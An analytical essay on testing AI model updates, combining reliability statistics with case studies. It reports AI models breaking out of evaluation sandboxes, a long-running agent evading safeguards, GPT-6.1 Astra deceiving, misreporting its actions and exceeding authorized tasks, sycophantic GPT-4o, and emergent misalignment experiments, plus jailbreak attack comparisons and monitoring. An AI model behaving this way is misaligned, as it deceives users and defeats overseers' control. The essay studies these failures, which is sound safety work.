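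Old tests can also make a new model look safer than it is. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused sets of attacks from earlier red-teaming instead of having people attack the new model directly. On one set, made against o3-mini, that model avoided unsafe answers only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI said o3-mini's low score was "not unexpected" because the attacks were made against that model alone. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.5 would probably have scored below 51% on attacks made specifically against it. Reusing old attacks saves a lot of time, but having people attack the new version for a few hours would show how it handles attacks designed for it.

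### When the update is the fix

Testing an update that fixes a known fault can leave users with that fault for longer. OpenAI argues that developers should start reducing a risk as soon as its effects appear. It could hardly have waited 20 business days for tests before making its emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, which was meant to reduce flattery.

Whether to delay a repair for testing depends on how the harm from the existing fault compares with the harm from faults the repair might introduce. Suppose the existing fault harms 100 users a day and testing would take 20 days, so 2,000 more people would be harmed during the wait. The repair has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault, and testing would catch 80% of such faults. If a new fault would harm 10,000 people before anyone noticed it, testing would spend those 20 days to protect an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 400 people,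 so the developer should release the repair at once. If a new fault would harm 100,000 people, testing would protect an average of 4,000, and the wait would be worthwhile.

Developers often combine a repair with other changes. The urgency of the repair doesn't justify releasing a new browsing tool in the same update without testing it. Repairs can also be less complete than they look. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that a patch meant to make a model forget something may remove the visible behaviour while leaving traces that reappear when a user rephrases the request or someone fine-tunes the model.

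A developer can often protect users while it tests a repair by restoring an older version or limiting access. OpenAI paused its long-running model, added safeguards, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, had it not timed out. Outsiders might not call that low severity, but they can disagree only because OpenAI ran the check and published the example. Replaying known failures is a reasonable minimum for an urgent repair, and it doesn't have to take long.

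### When the test is the danger

In 2026, some evaluations caused the kind of incident they were meant to help prevent. The break-in at Hugging Face, the breaches by Anthropic's models and the unauthorised GitHub post all happened during evaluations. If every test of an agent carries some chance of such an incident, retesting each small update adds to the risk.

OpenAI's account of its long-running model is useful evidence for this argument, although the company concluded that it needed better tests and closer supervision. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a person has looked at it.

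OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards since restoring internal access several weeks earlier. That report was about one model in internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened the same month in a cyber evaluation that lacked those safeguards.

Skipping a test doesn't make the model any safer. A model that would break out of a developer's sandbox might do something similar on a customer's computer, probably with fewer people watching. The risk of a break-in during testing also depends heavily on the kind of test. There is almost no risk when a model answers written questions about biology without tools, but much more in a hacking exercise with a route to the internet. This risk is a good reason to isolate agents properly and perhaps to run fewer agent tests on minor updates, but it gives developers no reason to drop the written tests.

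### Previews of new flagships

Several of these arguments don't apply to a preview of a new flagship model. If the model is more capable than anything already available, its developer can't argue that a similar model exists, and if it has a new base model, the developer can't argue that the change in training is small. The release also doesn't fix an existing fault. A shortage of testers is a reason to test such a preview more, because the point of testing minor updates less is to leave testers time for new flagships.

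The arguments about learning and reversibility can still apply to a preview if access is limited, someone monitors its use, and the weights stay private. Claude Mythos Preview fits these conditions fairly well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not after Google opened it to all of its free users. Although Google could still withdraw the model, it no longer had a small group in which to find problems first.

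GPT-4.5 was a less typical preview. OpenAI called it a research preview and "not a frontier model", because it scored below o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Given 12 attempts at each task, it solved only 2% of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that the model's marginal risk was low, even though it was the company's largest yet. It could do so only because it had run automated tests throughout training and again on the version it launched. METR, an outside evaluator, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint.

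## How much does a predecessor's record of use show about its successor?

By the time a developer updates a popular chatbot, people may have had billions of conversations with the existing version. If no disaster followed, the developer has evidence of its safety on a scale that no test before release could match, from users who do things testers would never think of. Ignoring that evidence seems wasteful when a closely related version is ready. OpenAI's new directors made a form of this argument in 2024, when they defended the release of ChatGPT by saying that its underlying model had already been available for more than eight months.

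The argument holds only if the record shows that the old model is safe, and if the new model shares that safety. Both are questions of probability, and engineers who assess software for reactors, railways and cars have worked on them since at least the 1990s.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose each use of a model has the same small probability p of causing some serious event, independently of every other use. The chance that n uses pass without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record would be a remarkable coincidence if p were large, so it counts against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject values that would make the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies

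(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an event hasn't occurred in n uses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 uses without the event, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. After 10 billion conversations without it, the rate could still be 3 in 10 billion, so a developer expecting another 10 billion can't rule out three events among them. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

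According to a message in a safety engineers' mailing-list discussion, *What do we know about software reliability?*, the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood has a rule that software that has run for n hours without a fault has about a 50% chance of failing in the next n hours. One way to get this result is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. After n hours without a fault, the probability density for the rate p is then n·e^(−np), and the chance of another n hours without a fault is ∫ n·e^(−np)·e^(−np) dp = ½.

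### How much driving would be enough

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

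A record with no deaths gives only an upper bound on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error on a count of x events is roughly 1.96/√x. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would set a useful bound.

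Companies have since driven much further. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports about 220 million miles across five cities by March 2026. It counts 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 50. The research behind this comparison has been peer reviewed, according to Quartz (2026). For deaths alone, however, even 220 million miles without one would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the record is little evidence of how safely they would drive on country lanes.

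In a reply in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objected to RAND's framing of the question. The researcher argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Driving can add quite a lot. Assessors usually work out how much with conservative Bayesian inference. They state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as being 90% sure that a failure rate is negligible, and the method finds the worst conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the record.

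*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for the worst-case chance that software survives its next m uses after k clean ones. If an assessor is 90% sure that a model's rate of serious events is practically zero, and has no idea what the rate is otherwise, the worst-case chance of a clean run before any use is 90%. After k clean uses, the worst-case chance that the next k will also be clean is 97.4%. Littlewood's rule of thumb, which assumes no confidence beforehand, gives 50%. Most of the difference comes from what the assessor knew before release, and for an AI model that knowledge would come largely from testing.

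This result also suggests expanding a preview in stages. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company uses its clean record so far to limit how far it expands use at the next stage. A developer could do this with a preview for a few dozen organisations, but not after opening the model to hundreds of millions of people, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro within days, because a single day's use might then exceed all earlier use.

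### Events that nobody notices

A fatal car crash is hard to miss, but a developer may never learn that someone used its chatbot to plan a crime. If the developer notices only a share d of serious events, the events it notices occur at the rate pd. The rule of three then gives pd ≤ 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(nd).

Suppose a developer would notice one in ten serious events and has noticed none in 10 billion conversations with a model. The upper bound on the rate of serious events is then 3/(10¹⁰ × 0.1), or 3 per billion conversations. The next 10 billion conversations could include 30 serious events, of which the developer would expect to notice three.

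Many incidents go unreported even on the roads. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that would raise the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles and the crash rate from 190 to 382, so people may report only half of all crashes. For most misuse of AI, nobody knows d, the share of cases that are detected. A developer that assumes 10% when the true share is 1% will underestimate the amount of misuse by a factor of ten. It could get a rough estimate of d by having red-teamers act out 200 cases of misuse on the live service and counting how many its staff or monitoring systems noticed. This would be better than a guess, but it would have the serious limitation of applying only to misuse that resembled the staged cases.

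Records can also lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a car should carry on or intervene, and which can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. They found that if a log counts failures without distinguishing the two, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the log cautiously. A developer would face a similar problem if it kept a single count of "bad answers" that combined needless refusals with dangerous help.

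Safety systems also make records harder to interpret. If a car's safety system brakes and there is no crash, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Similarly, a clean record for a chatbot with filters is evidence about the model and its filters together. It supports releasing an update that keeps the same filters, but not publishing the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without filters.

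### Clusters, delays and attackers who learn

The rule of three treats each conversation as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, point out that software failures often cluster, because inputs that cause failures tend to arrive one after another. They warn that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic".

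Their model adds one number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed immediately by another. When failures are rare, their formula implies that n clean uses provide only about as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average and the upper bound is ten times higher. If λ is 1, a clean record of any length provides no more evidence than a single clean use.

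A model may resist misuse for months until someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its refusals, and posts it online. Thousands of people may then use it within a week. The model may have had billions of conversations before that, but most were about topics like homework and recipes and could not have revealed the weakness. Suppose one conversation in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, so that ten billion conversations include 10,000 attempts. If the developer would notice one success in ten, a clean record shows only that fewer than 3 attempts in 1,000 succeed.

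A deeper problem is that attackers, unlike the roads a car drives on, search for weaknesses and share what they find, so p can rise while the model stays the same. A better model may also attract more capable attackers. If a new version is good at hacking, criminals who ignored the old one may try it, and the old record contains none of their attempts.

Some harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose it takes a year for anyone to connect a crime to a chatbot, and the total number of conversations doubles every six months. Then only a quarter of the conversations are more than a year old, so only 2.5 billion out of 10 billion are old enough to count. If people notice one event in ten, the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 3 to 12 in a billion conversations. A preview released two months ago has no usable record for such harm, however many people have tried it.

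### Passing the record to a new version

Frequent updates divide the record of use into short periods. OpenAI made a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks. If a service has 10 billion conversations a year and changes its model that often, each version gets only about 2 billion. A developer that wants to use the whole record has to argue that evidence about one version also applies to the next.

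IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, doesn't count a predecessor's record as evidence about its successor. It accepts past use only from an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They consider this too strict. A small change can radically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, if a little less so.

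Other rules allow more reliance on a predecessor. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires a changed railway system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. The EU Code of Practice similarly lets an AI developer compare an update with a safe reference model.

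How far the evidence carries over depends on how sure the developer is that the new version is no worse. Let A be the predecessor's rate of serious events, B the successor's rate, and L the highest acceptable rate. Suppose there is a 5% probability that A exceeds L, and the developer is 90% sure that B is no higher than A. Then B exceeds L with probability at most 15%. The proof takes two lines:

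- If A ≤ L and B ≤ A, then B ≤ L. So B can exceed L only if A > L or B > A.
- Therefore P(B > L) ≤ P(A > L) + P(B > A) ≤ 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

The proof doesn't assume that the two versions' rates are independent, but it requires real probabilities. A 95% upper bound from the rule of three can be read as a 5% probability that the rate is above the bound if every rate was equally plausible beforehand. Otherwise the developer has to justify the 5% another way.

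More use of the old model can reduce only the 5%. Even if the developer knew for certain that the predecessor was acceptable, there could still be a 10% chance that the successor wasn't. Once the old model has a reasonably long record, the developer will learn more by comparing the two versions than by waiting for another billion conversations with the old one.

### Why a few new tests help so much

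The 15% doesn't show how bad the successor might be. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, where the developers think the new system is better than the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure the new one is no worse. The table shows the highest failure probability for the next use that is consistent with those beliefs.

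| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Without tests, the assessor can't rule out that the new system fails every time, and this possibility accounts for nearly all of the 11%. Ten tests without a failure make it very unlikely and reduce the worst case by a factor of about 20. Littlewood and colleagues chose the figures for illustration, and the result holds only if the tests resemble real use. Even so, it is a strong argument against releasing an update untested just because its predecessor did well.

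The same method gives much less reassurance about very rare events. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that its old model causes a serious event in at most 3 of every billion conversations, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. It then runs 1,000 tests on the new model and finds no serious events. By the same formula, the worst-case chance of a serious event is about 6 in 100,000, or 20,000 times the rate claimed for the old model. A thousand tests can reveal a fault that appears once in 100 conversations, but even combined with the old model's record, they can't establish a rate of a few in a billion.

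Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting from the old system's probabilities and updating them with the new system's test results, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This is too optimistic, though it looks cautious, because it gives too little weight to the possibility that the old system was bad and the new one is just good enough to pass the tests but still mediocre. In one of their examples, this method gives a failure rate of about 9 in a million after 100,000 tests without a failure, whereas the conservative method gives 26 in a million.

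A very long clean record can make the successor harder to approve. Salako and colleagues calculated how much failure-free use a new version would need before an assessor could be 95% confident that it met its target. The old version's record reduced this requirement at first, and helped most at roughly 460 to 530 million clean uses under several sets of assumptions. Beyond that, the requirement rose and eventually grew without limit. The assessor had said only that the new version was probably no worse than the old one, so it was still possible that the old version was superb and the new one just missed the target. A longer old record increases the weight that case receives in the calculation.

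Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this unreasonable, since experience rarely suggests that excellent systems have inadequate successors. But they think an assessor who wants to rule it out should state the missing belief and support it with evidence. This makes some sense for AI developers, because it is easier to be 90% sure of matching a mediocre predecessor than an excellent one. A developer should therefore ask how sure it would be of matching the old model if that model were as good as its record suggests.

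### Grounds for believing that an update is no worse

The transfer argument depends on the 90%, which some updates justify better than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of a system that gains an independent safety monitor but is otherwise unchanged. The new system can fail only where the old one would also have failed, so it should be no worse, whatever the old failure rate was. Some doubt remains because safety additions have occasionally caused new faults. An AI developer could use this reasoning for an extra filter around an unchanged model, but not for further post-training, which can change the model's answer to any request.

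Without such a structural argument, Salako and colleagues suggest using the history of similar changes. If 2 of a developer's last 20 updates made a certain harm more common, the developer can claim at most about 90% confidence that the next one won't. Most developers could compile these figures from their own records, but they would also have to count updates whose faults emerged only later.

Some risk assessors, for example in the nuclear industry, treat the failure rates of similar systems as draws from one distribution and expect the next system's rate to be another draw. Applied to AI, this method would count each release as a single trial. A developer with 30 releases and no catastrophe could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of catastrophe per release was below about 10%, even if people had used those models billions of times. Counting releases may be fairer than counting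 uses when a danger arrives with a new ability, because the danger would be absent from every conversation with the earlier models. The method still assumes that the next model is typical of the series, which is doubtful if each model is more capable than the last.

The conditions of use can also change while the software stays the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that a self-driving car with a good record in one environment may need far fewer clean miles in another, provided there is good reason to believe the second is no harder. Littlewood and colleagues describe a case in which this belief was wrong. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, where it faced conditions that its earlier record didn't cover. ChatGPT's release changed the conditions of use in a similar way by moving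 GPT-3.5 from programmers to the general public.

Littlewood and colleagues found that it helps enormously to have some confidence that the old system is perfect, meaning that it never fails in the relevant way. Engineers can sometimes argue this for simple software, such as a program that shuts down a reactor. Nobody could argue it for a chatbot's answers in general, but a chatbot may be completely unable to do a particular dangerous thing, and then its rate for that event is zero. If a developer is 95% sure that its old model can't help to build a certain weapon, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, it can be at least 85% sure that the new one can't help either. The evidence for the 95% has to come from capability evaluations, because a record of use looks the same whether the model is unable to help or nobody has asked it in the right way.

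### Where developers rely on earlier use

OpenAI reported seeing no serious evasion of its long-running model's new safeguards in several weeks of internal access. This is relatively good evidence because it comes from the same model, and the monitor follows whole sequences of actions, so d is probably high. But the sample is small. Suppose staff ran 20,000 tasks and the monitor would have caught 80% of serious evasions. The upper bound on the rate of serious evasions is then 3/(20,000 × 0.8), or about 1 in 5,300 tasks. If the public ran a million tasks a day at that rate, there would be nearly 190 serious evasions a day. The record therefore supports continued internal use much better than it supports a public launch.

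The EU Code's exception for reference models from before July 2025 also gives some weight to earlier use, but it doesn't require figures on how much a model has been used.

Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a good place to argue properly from a model's record of use, because they cover models that people are already using, and months of evidence may exist that wasn't available at launch. To count a clean record in favour of a model's successor, Anthropic could state how many relevant uses the model had, what share of serious events Anthropic would have noticed, how long such events take to surface, and why it believes the successor is no worse. Readers could then check the arithmetic. Stating only that no catastrophe has occurred would add little, because a model with a 1-in-20 chance of causing one would most likely have the same record.

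### Common harms, rare catastrophes and new abilities

The value of a record depends mainly on how rare the harm is. The table is based on the assumptions that the developer notices one event in ten and that the uses are independent.

| True rate of the harm | Clean use needed to show that the rate is no higher | Use needed to measure it to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 300,000 conversations | 9.6 million |
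| 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 9.6 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 30 billion | 960 billion |

A large chat service could measure a harm in the top row very quickly. Flattery, needless refusals, false statements and bad health advice may well be common enough to belong there. A predecessor's record is excellent evidence for these harms because it gives the developer a baseline, and a few days of limited use will show whether the successor differs. OpenAI was already giving updates to a small share of users first, so it might have caught the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o at that stage if it had measured flattery.

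The harms in company safety policies are closer to the bottom row, and they are so severe that even one event in a billion conversations could be intolerable for a service that has billions. Such events are also likely to be clustered, delayed and caused by people who hide what they are doing, and each of these makes the required record longer. A clean record makes it less likely that using a model routinely leads to catastrophe, but it can't show that the risk is low enough to accept.

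A predecessor's record of use provides no evidence about abilities that only its successor has. If a model can't write a working exploit, its record will contain none, but that record is no guide to a successor that can. No amount of trouble-free use of earlier Claude models could have revealed Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, which Anthropic discovered by testing the new model.

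## Can a small update change a model's risks sharply?

A small update can sharply change how a model tends to behave. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each made a routine change to a popular chatbot and had to undo it within days because the chatbot had started behaving badly. The evidence on whether small updates can sharply change a model's safeguards is more mixed, and the evidence about dangerous abilities comes mainly from small samples and developers' own judgements. Much of the case for lighter testing depends on the fact that a new version usually resembles the one before it.

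Some of the updates may have involved more training than their version numbers suggest, which outsiders can rarely check.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o meant to make the model's personality more intuitive. By 27 April it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that pursue human approval above all else. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect people's mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

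OpenAI's first explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, from 2 May, is more specific. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

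Suppose the main training signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three new signals scores it 0.4 points above. If the company adds only one new signal, the flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind, so training continues to favour frankness. If it adds all three, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training favours flattery instead. Staff who tested each new signal separately would not see this reversal.

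OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results, and it released the update.

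The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well in the trial whether or not its answers had improved.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days before changing the system prompt and then restoring the old version, so some users had the sycophantic model for up to about five days. Afterwards, it promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could measure them only indirectly and user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch in an optional "alpha" phase. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because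 it had concluded that no launch was "small".

OpenAI's account is fairly credible because much of it is embarrassing for the company. But neither account gives a sycophancy score for the old and new versions, so the best evidence that the change was large is that OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI was also tentative about the cause. It said the individual changes "may have played a part", but didn't report retraining the model without each one in turn to check.

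### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025 xAI caused a more obvious failure without changing its language model. Late on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok, the chatbot that replies to people on the social network X, added outdated instructions to the model's input. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI disabled the chatbot on X about 16 hours after the update.

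The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation in full. The company ran experiments, including ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. It traced the behaviour to three of the added instructions. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, when a thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to go along with it instead of refusing. Other services that used the same language model were unaffected.

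xAI normally tests a new language model by itself, then connects it to the chatbot and tests the whole system, including its instructions. It didn't explain whether this software update went through either stage. Testing the language model alone would have been useless, because that part hadn't changed. A test of the whole system with a few hostile threads would probably have found the fault quickly, since the fault was so visible in public. xAI ran such a test after deleting the instructions, using simulations of the posts that had caused the trouble, and said that it had added further checks before release.

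This is xAI's own account, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the system as it was that day. Elon Musk, who runs the company, first said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts, which fits the later explanation reasonably well but leaves out the company's role in making Grok so compliant. Either way, the case is strong evidence against basing the amount of testing on the amount of new training, because this update involved no new training.

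### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should rule over people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

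Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a version of the data in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These models' behaviour on other topics didn't deteriorate in this way. The code had the same flaws in both cases, so the flaws alone can't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned something general, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users, and applied it to other topics.

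The effect also appeared in a newer model. AINews reported that Evans's team had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and found new malicious behaviour, such as trying to trick users into revealing their passwords. When the team trained the model on secure code, the behaviour didn't appear. Evans said that ideally a science would let researchers predict such effects.

These experiments show that narrow training can change behaviour broadly, but not how often ordinary updates do so. The researchers chose unusually bad training data, and the 20% figure comes from questions they selected, not from typical conversations. The experiments also don't show a problem with GPT-4.1 as OpenAI released it, because the password theft appeared only after further training on insecure code. A developer could still include harmful examples by accident, since nobody can read every item in a large training set.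 Because the effects appeared far from the subject of the training, the developer would need to run a few tests on topics the update wasn't supposed to affect.

### GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser

OpenAI had not published a system card for GPT-4.1 when others began comparing it with GPT-4o. The security firm SplxAI published the most detailed comparison, *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), a week after the model's release. SplxAI built a chatbot for a fictional financial company and instructed it to protect passwords, discuss only finance and refuse various kinds of misuse. The firm then ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks on the chatbot, once with it running on GPT-4o and once on GPT-4.1.

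With the same instructions, the GPT-4.1 version was vulnerable to three times as many attacks. SplxAI's summary gives "more than 2x" for the same comparison, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The firm then edited the instructions to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, but this didn't help and in some cases made the results worse. When it wrote new instructions from scratch, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks.

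The last result suggests that GPT-4.1 wasn't simply less safe. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions more literally than earlier models. That improvement may have weakened the old safeguards, because an instruction that GPT-4o interpreted broadly could leave gaps for GPT-4.1. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, SplxAI's team took four to five hours to write instructions that worked. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the firm, said it was very hard to spell out everything a model mustn't do. Many companies would probably have switched models without rewriting their instructions, which would have left them with weaker safeguards.

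The test has several weaknesses. SplxAI sells tools for testing AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about changing models. It used its own products to strengthen the instructions and run the attacks, and it keeps the full list of attacks secret. It wrote the original instructions for GPT-4o, which gave the older model an advantage, and it didn't try the final instructions on GPT-4o. Chance is unlikely to explain a threefold difference across more than 1,000 attacks, but all of them targeted one imaginary chatbot. Some of the 11 categories, such as profanity and mentioning competitors, would matter more to the company's reputation than to anyone's safety.

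The other evidence on GPT-4.1 suggests a smaller change. Anthropic tested several OpenAI models and found that both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would cooperate with misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it had no obvious reason to favour one of these models over the other. If GPT-4o already cooperated with misuse, GPT-4.1 may have added little misuse risk in general, even if it was much worse in one chatbot.

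OpenAI responded to CyberScoop by pointing to its safety policy, which focuses on severe harms. But a bank has a problem if its chatbot reveals a password after a model change, even if that problem is far too small for the policy to cover.

Jailbreak results also depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025) describes an audit of GPT-4.5 by Holistic AI, another company with a commercial interest in AI oversight. The model resisted 36 of the 37 jailbreak prompts (97.3%), which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. It had scored 34% on OpenAI's academic jailbreak test. Neither number is much use unless readers know which attacks were used, and a comparison between versions is fair only if both face the same ones.

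### How much more able is a newer checkpoint?

The UK AI Security Institute provides the most direct comparison of dangerous abilities between two versions of a model with the same name. In one of its network-attack tests, a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one in 6 of 10. This doubling looks alarming for a change that most customers would never notice.

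But ten attempts are very few. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally capable, so that the nine successes were spread over the 20 attempts by chance. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 attempts into two groups of ten, and in 34,166 of them the newer checkpoint gets six or more of the nine successes. Counting equally large differences in the other direction as well, the probability is

2 × 34,166 / 184,756 ≈ 0.37.

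A gap this large would appear more than a third of the time even if nothing had changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The newer checkpoint was probably better, with a probability of about 90% if every success rate was equally plausible beforehand. That is enough of a warning for a developer to take seriously when deciding whether to test further, but ten attempts are too few to show how much the ability has grown. The older checkpoint could already do the whole task at least some of the time, so the newer one hadn't acquired a new ability.

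Two later OpenAI updates showed clearer gains. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, solved 50.3% of tasks on a coding-agent test, compared with a published 21.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI also judged that the new version met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had been the first model to reach that level, in September 2026, so the previous Terra evidently hadn't. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra but halved the price. By October, anyone judging the Terra line's risk by its low price and modest name would have badly underestimated it.

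The change in risk from an update can be difficult to measure. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the results varied with the tester and the subject tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it was the first model the company had released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not reached. He calls the gain on one test, which asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model, a huge jump. On biology, OpenAI's broader tests showed a slight decline, the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. On hacking, the security firm Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

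A model can cross a threshold with only a small gain in ability if it was already just below it. Outsiders need the scores from before and after the update to know whether the model changed much.

### The successor OpenAI kept back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Customers had been using its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for a few weeks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

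Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the new version had improved at complex tasks and was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes continued without asking for permission, and tried to use outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the improvement and the fault. They may be related because a model that has learned to keep going past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. This is only a possible explanation, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

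A developer that measured only ability would have seen a better model and released it. The faults appeared in tests of propensity, which compared the model with its predecessor. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI had promised to let deception block a launch. Its 2026 decision was consistent with that promise, although Jain didn't publicly connect the two.

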